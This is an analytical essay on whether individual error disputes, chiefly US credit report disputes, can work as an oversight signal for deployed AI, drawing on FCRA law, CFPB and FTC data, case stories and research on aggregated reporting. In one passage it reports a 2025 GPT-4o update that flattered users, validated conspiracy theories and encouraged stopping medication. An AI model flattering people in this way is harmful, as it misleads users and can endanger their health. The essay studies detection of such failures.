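# Can individual error disputes work as an oversight signal for deployed AI?

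## What an error dispute is and what oversight would ask of it

An error dispute is a person's claim, made to the organisation responsible, that a particular record, decision or output about them is wrong. People dispute credit report entries, refused benefits, rejected insurance claims, closed accounts and answers from AI assistants. Dispute procedures mostly exist to settle single cases, but they might also serve oversight if enough of the people who run into a fault report it and someone reads their reports together. The fullest evidence on this comes from US credit reporting, where Congress created a legal right to dispute in 1970 and the industry has run disputes through an electronic network since 1993.

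### A loan that belonged to someone else

Rebecca Sheppard is an accountant in Colorado. Her credit report, the borrowing history that lenders check, listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. The investigative newsroom ProPublica (2026) followed her attempts to have the loan removed. Her credit score had dropped by roughly 85 points, and she saw no way to qualify for the more accessible home she hoped to move into with her disabled father. She disputed the loan twice with Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three companies that dominate US credit reporting. In June 2025 she turned to their regulator. All three companies replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing the documents she had sent. In December she tried again by certified mail and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager stating that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion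 replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three companies in January 2026.

TransUnion would not discuss her case, but told ProPublica that it cannot change a lender's information without sufficient documentation and a clear instruction from the consumer. The companies also complain that they receive many illegitimate filings from credit repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative entries. That is a reason to check who is writing, but here the check stopped a real person who had a letter from the lender's side.

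Sheppard was dealing with several organisations. A credit bureau, such as TransUnion, compiles and sells credit reports on people, who cannot opt out. A furnisher is the lender, debt collector or other firm that supplies the account data in those reports. Lenders also buy the reports, so a bank is often both furnisher and customer. The main regulator is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that supervises credit bureaus and takes complaints about them. The CFPB first described the system in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012). At that time, each bureau held files on more than 200 million adults and received monthly updates on over 1.3 billion accounts from about 10,000 furnishers.

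A complaint, unlike a dispute, is a report to a regulator or other outside body. Sheppard filed one complaint, in June, and her other three attempts were disputes. The distinction matters because the CFPB publishes the outcomes of complaints, but the bureaus do not publish how many people get help through their internal channels.

### The right to dispute a credit report

The right comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The current text, *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* in the U.S. Code, requires a bureau that receives a dispute to carry out a free "reasonable reinvestigation", generally within 30 days, or up to 45 if the consumer sends further relevant information during that time. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the bureau must notify the furnisher and pass on all the relevant information it has received. Most disputes and furnishers' answers are sent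 through an electronic network called e-OSCAR. If the item proves inaccurate or incomplete, or if it "cannot be verified", the bureau must delete or modify it and tell the furnisher, so the law can require a change even when no error has been proven.

A bureau may end the process early if it reasonably finds a dispute frivolous or irrelevant, for instance because the consumer gave too little information to investigate. A consumer who loses may add a short statement to the file. The original Act asked only that bureaus reinvestigate "within a reasonable period of time". Congress rewrote the procedure in 1996, and in 2003 it specified that the purpose of a reinvestigation is to determine whether the disputed information is inaccurate. Consumers still have this right after the recent cuts at the CFPB. The agency's guidance page *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?*, last reviewed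 in September 2026, still advises people to contact both the bureau and the company that supplied the data.

Almost all of this procedure concerns one item in one person's file. A bureau must maintain procedures to keep a deleted item from reappearing in that file, and may reinsert it only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. The procedure does not require a bureau that has found a wrong entry to look for the same mistake in anyone else's file. Other parts of the Act go further, requiring bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" and, since 2003, requiring the regulator to compile complaints from people who appear to have already filed a dispute, send them to the bureaus and report to Congress every year. But the requirement to compile cases covers only complaints, and the far more numerous disputes stay with the companies.

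### Three jobs a dispute might do

Case correction means fixing the one record or decision that someone disputed. Detection means recognising that many separate cases share a fault. Cause correction means fixing the fault in the data, rule or model that produced the error, so that it doesn't affect other people. An overseer needs detection and cause correction, and an oversight signal makes both possible. An oversight signal is information from which someone with power to act can learn that a system is failing, and roughly where.

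For Sheppard, case correction would have meant deleting one loan. Finding the cause would take more work. The loan servicer (the firm that manages the account) may have recorded her as a borrower, or a bureau's software may have matched the account to her because she had once shared a name or an address with her ex-husband. The CFPB describes both kinds of error. A servicer error seems more likely, because all three bureaus listed the loan and each uses its own methods to match accounts to people. If so, other former spouses may have the same problem, and deleting the loan from Sheppard's file would not help them.

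Even a successful correction can be temporary. The CFPB noted that some furnishers fail to permanently change their own records after a consumer wins a dispute, and then report the faulty information again.

A large number of disputes is also not enough for detection on its own. In 2011 the bureaus received about 8 million contacts from consumers, disputing between 32 and 38 million items. Yet as far as the CFPB could tell, they did not regularly measure how often each furnisher's accounts drew disputes. A footnote in the agency's study suggests counting disputes per thousand accounts, comparing each credit card issuer with other card issuers, and reviewing the processes of those far above the average. That could uncover the root causes of many disputes at once. The idea was not unusual, and one bureau had already adopted special policies for disputes about small collection debts.

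Disputes can also be useful for oversight when they fail to correct individual records. A bureau may wrongly refuse a hundred disputes about the same loan servicer, and those refusals would still be valuable to an overseer who could see them together. Similarly, a furnisher might fix its software but leave last year's wrong entries in place.

A single fault in student loan reporting can cause errors in many borrowers' credit reports. *Education Dept. Faces Suit Alleging Double Loan Reporting* (Varona, 2026) reports that a New York borrower filed a proposed class action in February 2026. The borrower alleges that the US Department of Education has been making loan balances appear doubled on credit reports, so that a total of $150,000 showed up as $300,000. If the allegation is true, each affected borrower could dispute the error and win, but a single repair at the department would help them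 all. *Democratic senators raise alarm over credit reporting errors from student loan servicers* (Davis, 2026) reports that in June a group of senators pressed the three credit bureaus over errors from federal loan servicers. The *Letter from Senators Warren, Dems to Credit Reporting Companies* asserts that servicers have "systematically reported inaccurate data" in the past. A class action and a letter from senators are laborious ways to find a pattern of errors. However, both make accusations, and neither establishes that the bureaus' dispute channels had missed a pattern they could have detected.

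Discussions of contesting automated decisions have tended to focus on correcting individual cases. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions responding to a discussion paper on AI and found no consensus on what contestability is, though submissions commonly viewed it as a protection for individuals. Most called for the same processes as for human decisions, with an emphasis on human review. That is sensible for the person affected, but a reviewer who sees one file at a time can get that file right and never learn that a thousand others contain the same mistake.

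### The chain from error to repair

For a dispute to end in cause correction, a whole series of things has to happen:

1. The system produces an error.
2. The person it affects notices.
3. That person disputes it.
4. Someone investigates the claim against independent evidence.
5. Someone combines the results with those of other disputes.
6. Someone with the power to fix the cause does so.

Sheppard's dispute got through the first three steps and, on her account, failed at the investigation. Shelby Roberts's case shows why that step needs to be independent. Roberts, a tenant in North Carolina, disputed a $791.14 debt that she said her former landlord had invented. The furnisher, Carter-Young, was a collection agency working for the landlord. According to her complaint, the agency investigated only by asking the landlord to recertify the debt, which it did several times. Judge Quattlebaum (2025)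 set out this history in *Shelby Roberts v. Carter-Young, Inc* for a federal appeals court, which sent her claim back to the lower court without deciding whether the investigation was reasonable. The entry disappeared only after Roberts sued the landlord and settled, and the landlord told Carter-Young to report the debt as invalid. An investigation that checks only with the source of an error can confirm that two databases match, but not that either is right.

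Case correction can end once someone has investigated the dispute and changed the record. Oversight needs the remaining steps too, but it can tolerate more failures in the early ones. Suppose that one fault damages 10,000 records and only one in a hundred of the people affected disputes the error. The other 9,900 people get no correction, but the 100 disputes may be enough to expose the fault if someone puts them together. At the same rate, a fault that affects 50 people would produce half a dispute on average. Low participation therefore leaves most individual errors uncorrected, while its effect on detection depends on the size of the fault. Large faults may still show, but those confined to small groups will usually be missed.

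In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose aggregated individual reporting, which means collecting reports from individuals about one specific system and analysing them together to evaluate it. They accept that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a system-level problem, and they treat an accumulation of similar reports as the evidence. Their definition also requires the body that runs the mechanism to be prepared to act when the reports reveal a particular kind of failure.

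Most statistics about disputes describe only one part of the chain. The reporting rate is the share of people who experience an error and then dispute or report it. The upheld share is the share of disputes or appeals decided in favour of the person who brought them. The relief rate is the share of complaints that a company reports closing with a change in the consumer's favour. None of these is an error rate. A high upheld share, for example, might come from a bad system, or from a decent one whose users appeal only when their case is very strong. To learn how often a system errs, an overseer can use a random audit, which means checking a random sample of cases whether or not anyone noticed an error or disputed the outcome. The audit still needs some trustworthy evidence to check each case against.

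### Deployed AI, and why a credit record is the easier case

Deployed AI here means any AI system in real use whose errors affect actual people. Many such systems decide, or help an official or company decide, who gets a loan or a benefit, whether an insurer pays a claim, or which posts a platform removes. The term also covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, although they mostly produce answers rather than decisions. Some products fall between the two. An AI scribe that writes up doctors' appointments, one of the examples Dai and colleagues use, creates a record about a patient, and its mistakes resemble a wrong entry on a credit report. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a 2017 workshop paper in which Vaccaro and Karahalios also looked to credit, studying credit scoring, courts and insurance claims as existing models for algorithmic appeals. Legal rights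 to contest the outputs of deployed AI vary a great deal.

A credit record is easier to dispute than most of what AI systems produce, because it states a fact. Either Sheppard owed the $240,000 or she didn't, and a loan agreement can settle the matter. A refusal of credit may instead rest on a prediction that applicants like this one often fail to repay, and one applicant who would have repaid does not prove that prediction wrong. A decision to remove a post applies a rule whose meaning people dispute in good faith. With an assistant, there may be no agreed right answer, and the same question can get a different reply the next time. So if overseers learn little from disputes about credit records, which can often be checked against a document, they probably would not learn much more from disputes alone in these other cases. Success with credit records would be a weaker guide to how well disputes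 work elsewhere.

Even here the facts are not always simple. In the Roberts case the court held that a consumer suing a furnisher must point to an inaccuracy that is "objectively and readily verifiable". "Furnishers are not tribunals," Quattlebaum wrote, and they need not judge claims of fraud or retaliation. Whether someone has paid a debt, or whether the debt ever existed, can meet the test. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Virginia Federal District Court Confirms FCRA Doesn't Reach Legal Disputes* (2026) describes a later court applying the same test to a claim against a bank. Public Citizen's *McFadden v. Experian Information Solutions* shows how hard the line is to draw. A car dealership paid off the McFaddens' old loan by mistake, and the bank closed the account, so the couple could make no further payments. The bank later refunded the dealership and reported the couple as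 having missed payments and then as in default. Experian did not change the entry, and a district court found no readily verifiable inaccuracy for it to resolve. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represents the couple on appeal, argues that the court misapplied the test. The dates and payments can be checked, but whether a borrower can be late on an account that the bank has closed is a different kind of question, and much closer to those that automated decisions raise.

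## Three views of what disputes can do

People who study, run or fight dispute systems disagree about how much of the chain from error to repair can work in practice, and most lean towards one of three views. The detection view is that the people a system harms know things about its failures that its makers do not, so their disputes can expose faults that testing misses. The absorption view is that organisations use dispute procedures to close complaints one at a time so that they don't have to change anything. The distortion view is that disputes are too one-sided and too easy to game to measure how well a system works. More than one view can be right, as when a dispute channel carries good information (detection) that its owner has no reason to read (absorption).

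### Detection: affected people know things that testers do not

Victoria Apodaca, a schoolteacher in New Mexico, was trying to buy a house in 2003 when she found a bankruptcy on her Equifax credit report. It belonged to a Victoria Lopez Apodaca in the same state, whose Social Security number matched hers in seven of nine digits. Apodaca sent Equifax the other woman's bankruptcy petition and pointed out that their Social Security numbers differed. Wu (2009) tells her story in *Automated Injustice*, a critique of the dispute system written for the National Consumer Law Center, a US nonprofit that works for low-income consumers.

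Apodaca's dispute gave Equifax information that a routine check of its database would probably have missed. *Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019) reports that the bureaus match accounts to people using only seven of the nine digits in a Social Security number, so by that rule the two women looked like one person. Her dispute therefore pointed to a possible cause of the error and to other people at risk, namely those who share a name and most of a Social Security number with a stranger.

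Dai and colleagues make a similar argument about AI systems. A developer can test only for failures it has thought of, and people use general-purpose models in far more ways than anyone can anticipate. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found it validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had missed the problem before release and withdrew the update about a week later, after users had posted many examples on social media. Dai and colleagues think luck played a part, because the model's flattery seemed to affect everyone and made for funny posts, so the examples spread. OpenAI might never notice a duller failure that affects only a small group.

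They designed aggregated individual reporting to catch those quieter failures. Because the reports all concern one product, such as Claude or one bank's loan algorithm, a pattern in them describes a property of that product, and someone can act on it. The people who may report, called the affected population, can include people who don't use the product. An AI scribe's mistake can harm a patient who never used the scribe, and relatives may notice a chatbot's effect on someone before that person does.

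What the reports can achieve depends heavily on the administrator that collects and combines them. A developer that runs its own mechanism knows when it changed the product and can repair it directly, but it can also ignore or hide the findings. A nonprofit or government agency is independent, but it sees little beyond the reports and has to rely on publicity or legal action. A hospital that buys an AI scribe is in between, since it can press the supplier and change how its own doctors use the tool.

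The process consists of individual reporting, aggregation and action. Individual reports reveal failures that nobody was looking for. Aggregation continues for as long as people use the product and shows whether a failure recurs and whom it affects. For example, if doctors' reports showed that an AI scribe tends to make mistakes when patients must take a medicine on a schedule, the hospital could warn its doctors and report the pattern to the supplier.

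Most existing channels fall short of this definition. AI incident databases mostly collect news events about AI systems in general, and companies that pay outsiders to find flaws usually resolve them one by one. Dai and colleagues contrast the CFPB's complaint database with VAERS, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which has to reply. VAERS officials look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. As far as Dai and colleagues know, patterns in the CFPB's database have never led to enforcement or legislation. They blame the database's design, because academics did find worrying trends when they analysed the same complaints as a group.

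Dai and colleagues made their recommendation the title of the version for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. Researchers who want "democratic" AI have mostly asked how the public might shape a model before its release. Dai and colleagues point out that citizens keep the right to object to a government after electing it, and they think people who live with an AI system should have a similar right.

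Economists had already made a version of the detection argument about courts. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asks why legal systems let disappointed litigants start appeals instead of leaving a higher court to choose which decisions to reconsider. He argues that litigants have information about whether a decision was wrong. If wrongly treated people appeal more often than rightly treated people, the cases the higher court hears will contain an unusually large share of errors. The court can then correct mistakes while hearing only a fraction of all cases, which may cost less than improving every trial.

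Shavell set out the condition compactly in *Reply to a Comment* (1996). Let *E* be what a person can expect to gain from an appeal if the decision was an error, *N* what a person can expect to gain if it was not, and *C* the cost of appealing. *E* is larger than *N*. If

*E* > *C* > *N*,

people will appeal when there was an error and only then. Suppose an appeal costs $50 in time and postage, a wronged person expects to gain $200 and a rightly treated person expects $20. Only the wronged person will bother. If the rightly treated person could expect $80, both would appeal, but a $50 fee would raise the cost to $100 and separate them again. If the appeal cost $300 neither would bring one, and a subsidy of $200 would restore the separation.

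Edward Schwartz objected that the judges in this model infer nothing from the appeal itself. If only wronged people appeal, a judge could reverse every appealed decision without reading the file. But once people noticed this, everyone would appeal, and appeals would no longer distinguish the wronged from the rest. Shavell replied, in part, that judges would think it improper to cite the fact of an appeal as a reason for a ruling. A credit bureau has no such professional code. Disputes stay informative only if someone keeps investigating them, even when most turn out to be justified.

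Appeals can also prevent errors. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models a judge who knows that either side will appeal if the decision is too far from the correct one. If the correct award is $1,000 and an appeal costs each side $100, the judge can award anything between $900 and $1,100 without provoking an appeal, and will stay within that range. In the basic model nobody appeals, so the right to appeal costs nothing to maintain. Random monitoring can also deter errors, but only if someone does the monitoring and pays for it.

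This makes appeals look better than random audits, but the comparison depends on both sides being able to appeal. Shavell notes that only the claimant can contest a decision on Social Security benefits, so the threat of appeal restrains only decisions that are too harsh. Similarly, a borrower will dispute a debt that isn't hers, but is unlikely to report one that the credit bureau left out. Under this model, a low number of disputes is also hard to interpret, because it might mean that the threat of disputes keeps decisions accurate, or that people don't know how to dispute them.

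The legal case for a right to contest AI decisions depends less on what overseers might learn from disputes. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observe that recent US proposals focus largely on governing whole systems, often before anyone uses them. They also want an individual right, based on the tradition of due process, to challenge decisions that seriously affect people. They compare designs for this right on two scales, from precise rules to flexible standards and from purely procedural guarantees to substantive rights. US credit reporting law mixes rules with standards, since it sets a 30-day deadline but requires only that the investigation be "reasonable". Evidence against the detection view would not settle whether people should have a right to contest, because someone could support it on due process grounds even if disputes taught overseers nothing.

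### Absorption: closing a case is cheaper than learning from it

Apodaca gave Equifax enough information to see the mistake. She sent at least four disputes over ten months, and Equifax deleted the last wrong account only after she sued. The National Consumer Law Center thinks outcomes like this result from how the credit bureaus make money.

As Wu argued, lenders are the bureaus' real customers. TransUnion received more than $6 million a year from a single lender, MBNA. A dissatisfied lender can move its business to another bureau, but a consumer cannot leave any of them. Lenders also report unpaid debts partly to collect them, so a bureau that investigated disputes vigorously could cost its customers money.

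Each dispute costs a credit bureau money, and lawsuits have revealed some of the figures. Equifax spent an average of $4.67 per dispute before mid-2004, when it still handled some of them itself. It then used a contractor in Jamaica at $1.08 per dispute, and later one in the Philippines at 57 cents per letter, however many accounts the letter disputed. The bureaus also charged furnishers at least 25 cents for each dispute form sent to them through e-OSCAR, so a letter about five accounts might cost Equifax 57 cents and bring in $1.25. At Experian, employees had to process about 13 fraud and identity theft disputes an hour to earn a pay incentive.

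The bureaus knew how to handle disputes more carefully, because each kept a list of "VIP" files, for people such as celebrities and politicians as well as its own employees, and gave their disputes to senior staff. These details are about twenty years old, and regulators have since forced some reforms, including better forwarding of consumers' documents. But in 2019 Wu and colleagues still described consumers as the bureaus' "commodity". In June 2026 the National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* compared a bureau that accepts whatever answer the furnisher gives to "a judge who always rules for the defendant".

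Learning from a dispute can cost a bureau even more than investigating it. If Equifax had responded to Apodaca's case by requiring all nine digits to match, it would have mixed up fewer people but also left some real debts off the debtors' files. According to Wu and colleagues, lenders would rather see a false black mark than miss a true one. If so, stricter matching would make credit reports worse for the lenders who buy them, which gives a bureau a reason to correct Apodaca's file but keep the matching rule. This is a stronger claim than saying the bureaus are careless or cheap, because it implies that handling each dispute better would not remove the cause of the errors.

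A procedure that closes cases can also make a system look accurate. The industry once claimed that fewer than 3% of credit reports were inaccurate. Wu explains that the study behind this figure counted a report as inaccurate only if the consumer had been refused credit, requested the report, disputed it and got the refusal reversed. Errors did not count if the consumer gave up along the way or got the loan at a higher price.

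A wider objection to individual remedies is that they make the person who was harmed responsible for fixing the error. That person has to notice it, find the documents and keep writing. MBNA's records show that it told one customer she had to prove she did not owe a debt. The National Consumer Law Center argues that this reverses the law, which requires bureaus to delete what they cannot verify. It cites a Florida case in which the bureau and the card lender refused to clear a victim's report even though the identity thief had pleaded guilty, and the court excused them.

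Individual remedies can also make a systematic fault look like a series of separate mishaps. Protect Borrowers' *Big Data & Big Errors* (2021) explains that a consumer generally cannot sue a furnisher that fixes an error within 30 days of a dispute, whatever harm the error did. Suppose a student loan servicer misreports 10,000 loans, 300 borrowers dispute the entries, and the servicer corrects those 300 within 30 days. Those 300 borrowers generally have no claim, and the other 9,700 have none against the servicer under the Fair Credit Reporting Act because they never disputed. A regulator could still step in, but the servicer has handled every dispute correctly and faces little private pressure to look for the remaining errors. Protect Borrowers concludes that furnishers have little incentive to report accurately in the first place.

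Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that human review of even a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes overall. If this is right, an organisation could grant everyone a human appeal and end up with a higher error rate, without ever examining the tool itself.

The National Consumer Law Center does not oppose disputes themselves. Wu and colleagues recommended a right to appeal a bureau's decision, independent investigations and stricter matching. They object to relying on companies to learn from disputes when someone other than the consumer pays those companies and nobody requires them to learn.

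### Distortion: disputes are a poor measure of anything

The CFPB's 2026 leadership worries about false claims in the same system. In June the CFPB announced that credit reporting complaints had grown from more than 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025, and blamed much of the growth on abuse. It listed credit repair firms, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, AI tools that act for individuals, and businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores. The agency said it could not treat complaint data as a reliable reflection of the market unless it fixed these problems.

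The CFPB went further on August 14, when it decided to stop publishing consumers' accounts, according to Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026). The CFPB argued that these accounts describe only negative experiences, give only one side and do not always allege a violation of the law. Nobody verifies them, and the agency does not think it practically could. In its view, publishing them misleads consumers and needlessly damages companies' reputations.

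The credit bureaus' trade group, the Consumer Data Industry Association, told the CFPB that it had been asking for a more accurate intake system for more than a decade. Its president, Dan Smith, wants the complaint portal to stay open to people who need help, but he argues that people who abuse it to remove accurate information undermine lending, which depends on accurate records. Lenders call this abuse credit washing, and National Mortgage News' *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints* reports that the association asked the CFPB to stop it. Experian, Equifax and TransUnion all allege a flood of "meritless", duplicative and robot-generated complaints, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Mullins (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, adds that the portal inflates its totals by mixing legal disputes with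 general expressions of dissatisfaction.

Most of these statements concern complaints, but much of the reasoning also applies to disputes. Disputes can increase without any change in accuracy, for example after a popular video about credit scores. Even the outcomes are hard to compare. The CFPB found that companies had been using different definitions of "closed with non-monetary relief", the complaint category that covers corrections to a credit report.

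Shavell's condition helps explain why gaming might be hard to stop. The law makes credit disputes free, so *C*, the burden of filing one, is only the effort of preparing it, and software that drafts letters reduces that effort further. *N*, the expected gain for someone whose bad entry is accurate, may be substantial, because the bureau has to delete even a true entry that it cannot verify. When *N* exceeds *C*, people with accurate entries have a reason to dispute too. Shavell's remedy is a fee, which the law rules out. The CFPB has instead introduced two-factor authentication for people who create accounts on its complaint portal, which works a little like a fee because it adds effort. But it adds effort for wronged people too, and some of them will give up. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) opposes any change that makes complaining about the bureaus harder.

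A large number of weak cases is a problem in itself. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, concludes that a legal system should not offer an appeal when the chance of success is below some threshold. Gaming may also do more damage to an overseer than to a clerk. A clerk can reject a baseless letter, but an overseer looks for many similar claims about the same system, which is what a credit repair firm creates when it sends one template for thousands of clients.

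Wu answered part of this in 2009. The industry estimated at the time that 30% of disputes involved credit repair firms, but Wu thought the bureaus could recognise most of these, because they challenged every negative entry, gave no specific reasons and often arrived in identical envelopes. The law already lets a bureau dismiss frivolous disputes, and dismissing other people's disputes too might even send desperate people to the repair firms. This was a good reply when the firms relied on form letters, but it is weaker now that an AI tool can write a different letter for each client, with plausible details. Bureaus probably now need to check the facts in a dispute instead of just its format.

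When the CFPB stopped publishing the accounts, its former chief technologist, Erie Meyer, defended the database in Protect Borrowers' *Trump CFPB Buries Financial Companies' Abuses*, calling it "the earliest warning system we have" for what is going wrong in the economy. The two sides are partly arguing about different uses. A one-sided set of reports can still lead someone to a fault, even if it doesn't measure how common the fault is. Apodaca's bankruptcy petition would have been just as good evidence if a million bots had written to Equifax that week, though someone would have had to find it among their letters.

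The CFPB accepts disputes as a way to correct a file. It now tells people to use up their dispute rights with the bureaus before they complain to it, and it still promises to monitor the complaints it receives. Sending people to the bureaus first may reduce abuse, but it also puts more of the evidence where outsiders cannot see it.

### Where the evidence could decide between them

The disagreement is partly about facts, starting with how many errors people dispute. Supporters of the detection view can accept a low reporting rate if the people who report come from every affected group. If people with little time or little knowledge of their rights don't report errors, the faults that mostly affect them will stay hidden, however many reports others file. Supporters of the distortion view raise the opposite problem, that people also dispute entries that were correct.

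An overseer might try to remove baseless claims by counting only the disputes that people won, but this would also remove many real errors if bureaus mostly repeat what furnishers tell them instead of finding the truth. Counting every dispute would keep those errors, along with everything the credit repair firms send. The problems that the absorption and distortion views describe therefore make each other harder to solve, and an overseer who believes both views would need some way to check cases independently.

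People on each side also interpret relief differently. The CFPB announced that the bureaus corrected or deleted more entries as complaints rose sharply in 2025. Perhaps the complaints were better founded than the agency suggests, or perhaps deleting an entry was cheaper than defending it. Companies may also grant relief mainly when they fear a regulator, in which case the relief rate would be a better measure of enforcement than of errors.

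Dai and colleagues concede most of what critics say about reports, including that they are one-sided and open to manipulation and that many people will never file one. They hope that statistical methods can adjust for differences in who reports, and that checking some reports would help. Adjustment is most plausible when the bias is stable. If one group reports twice as often as another, whatever the fault, an analyst can correct for it. The same correction could fail against a firm that changes its tactics whenever a bureau detects them.

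Finally, the lessons of credit reporting may not fully apply to AI. People can often prove a credit entry wrong with a document, but many of an assistant's answers can't be proved wrong that way. Errors may be easier to fix in AI, though. A wrong credit entry can come from any of thousands of furnishers, and a bureau that corrects its own copy may receive the error again the next month. An assistant's developer controls the model itself, and OpenAI removed the flattering version of ChatGPT for all its users by withdrawing one update.

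## How many errors ever become disputes

Calculating the share of errors that people dispute requires a count of the errors. In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, to study the accuracy of credit reports. The agency published its main results in 2012 and described them again, alongside a follow-up, in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015). Advocates still depend on the study. In June 2026 the National Consumer Law Center cited it, not a newer one, for the share of people with errors in their credit reports.

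### What people find when someone helps them look

Pilot studies had shown the FTC that people with low credit scores were less likely to volunteer and more likely to have errors that mattered. A sample of whoever replied would therefore have made credit reports look more accurate than they were. To avoid this, the FTC started from a random list of 174,680 people supplied by the three bureaus. It sent extra invitations to people with below-average scores and offered them $75 to take part and everyone else $25. Even so, only 2.2% of those in the lowest score band accepted, compared with 6.7% in one of the highest. After ten rounds of mailing, the FTC had 1,001 participants who resembled the wider population in credit score, age, gender and region. They may still have differed in ways the FTC could not match. For instance, people who already suspected an error had more reason to accept.

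Each participant had a trained helper, whom the FTC calls a study associate. The helper obtained the participant's three credit reports, posted copies to the participant and went through every entry with them by phone. If the participant thought something was wrong, the helper judged whether it was "material", meaning it concerned information used to calculate a credit score. For a material error, the helper also wrote the dispute letter. The participant only had to add a birth date and Social Security number, sign the letter and post it. At least eight weeks later, the helper obtained the reports again, and FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit scores, calculated how any changes had affected the participant's score.

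Of the 1,001 participants, 262 found at least one possible material error and disputed it. The bureaus changed something for 206 of them. Scores changed for 129 people, and 52 moved into a better risk tier, which might have got them a cheaper car loan. For more than half of the 129, no score changed by as much as 20 points, although FTC figures show that about one participant in 250 had a change of more than 100 points.

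Nobody checked the 206 people's entries against independent evidence, although advocates often describe them as people with verified errors. The FTC treated an error as confirmed if a bureau changed the entry after the dispute. Since a bureau must also delete what it cannot verify, bureaus may have deleted some accurate entries. Another 56 people got no change and 109 got only some of the changes they asked for, and the FTC could not tell whether the remaining entries were right. The true share of people with a material error could therefore be above or below 21%. When the FTC followed up a year later, half of the participants who still believed their reports were wrong planned to give up.

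The error rate also depends on whether a study counts people or reports. A 2011 study by the Policy & Economic Research Council, funded by the credit bureaus' trade group, used a similar design but gave its results per report and found a lower error rate. Someone with an error in one of their three reports counts as one person with an error in the FTC's figures, but as one bad report out of three in a per-report count. The FTC's approach makes more sense for someone applying for a mortgage, because lenders often combine all three reports.

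Consumer Reports, a nonprofit, has since asked people to check their own credit reports without a helper on the phone. In Consumer Reports (2021), 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers reported at least one mistake. Most of these mistakes were in names, addresses and other personal details. Ejaz (2021), in *Witness Statement of Syed Ejaz*, told a congressional committee that only 11% had found an error in their account information. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 44% of the people who managed to check their reports found an error, and 27% found one concerning a debt.

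The increase from 11% to 27% is not good evidence that credit reports got worse. Consumer Reports ran the 2024 survey with WorkMoney, a nonprofit that helps people lower their costs. WorkMoney invited its members by text message, and more than a third of respondents had household incomes below $20,000. In both years participants volunteered, and nobody checked whether the entries they objected to were wrong.

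Consumer Reports also ran a nationally representative survey of 2,087 adults in October 2023. Among those who had ever checked a credit report, 11% said they had spotted an error of any kind. That is a quarter of the 2024 volunteers' figure, even though it covers every report they had ever looked at. Differences in who took part explain some of the gap. But the volunteers also had instructions on spotting errors and had checked a report within the past month, while the survey respondents had to rely on memory. The FTC found possible errors 26% of the time in its representative sample, counting only material ones. These figures suggest that many people don't notice errors in the reports they check.

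### What people do on their own

The CFPB's 2012 paper estimated that, around the time of the FTC's study, as many as 44 million people a year obtained a copy of their credit file. About 26 million got it through a credit monitoring service and 15.9 million through the free annual report. Only about 1 million requested their file from a bureau after a lender had turned them down or offered them worse terms, which is when an error is most likely to have just harmed them.

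In 2011, between 1.3% and 3.9% of people with active credit disputed at least one item. The range is wide because the CFPB could not tell how many of the credit bureaus' 8 million contacts came from people who had written to more than one bureau.

In the FTC's study, 26% of participants filed a dispute, seven to twenty times the ordinary yearly share. Part of the difference is probably a backlog, since a first careful review can find errors that have been in a file for years. Much of the rest probably comes from the help participants received. Outside the study, a person has to think of ordering the reports, pass the identity check, understand the entries, decide which matter and write a letter, without being offered $25 or $75. The FTC's result is therefore better evidence of how many errors people could dispute than of how many they ordinarily do.

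We can't calculate the reporting rate, the share of people with errors who dispute them, by dividing the share of people who file a dispute (between 1.3% and 3.9%) by the share who have an error (21%). That calculation would give a rate between 6% and 19%.

Some people who filed disputes had accurate reports, but had misremembered a payment or hoped to remove a true but damaging entry. Others disputed a misspelled name, which the FTC would not have counted as a material error. Both groups make the reporting rate look higher than it is. Timing makes it look lower, because the FTC counted the errors in people's files at the time of its study, while the CFPB counted the disputes people filed during one year. If a woman disputes a debt in 2010, loses and gives up, she still has the error in 2011 but files no dispute that year, so the calculation treats her as someone who never reported it.

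The CFPB declined to estimate a dispute rate even for people who had seen their files. Dividing the eight million dispute contacts by the 44 million people who had obtained their files would give 18%, and the agency remarked that disputes appeared high by that comparison. But it did not know how many people had contacted several bureaus or had obtained their files in more than one way. Some people also dispute an entry that a lender told them about, without seeing the report.

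To measure the actual reporting rate, researchers would have to find the errors in a random sample of files and then check which ones the people affected had already disputed on their own. The FTC's sample was close to what this requires, but the FTC aimed to measure accuracy, and its helpers changed the behaviour that a study of reporting would need to observe.

### Who stays silent

For several reasons, the people who dispute are probably not a fair sample of the people with errors.

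Most people don't see their credit file in a given year. Even if 44 million did, that would be little more than a fifth of the adults with files. About a quarter of Consumer Reports' respondents in 2024 said they could not get their report. The bureaus check identity by asking questions based on what is in the file, so someone whose file contains another person's information may be unable to open it and discover the error. One respondent failed Experian's check because the questions were about the respondent's ex-husband and his wife.

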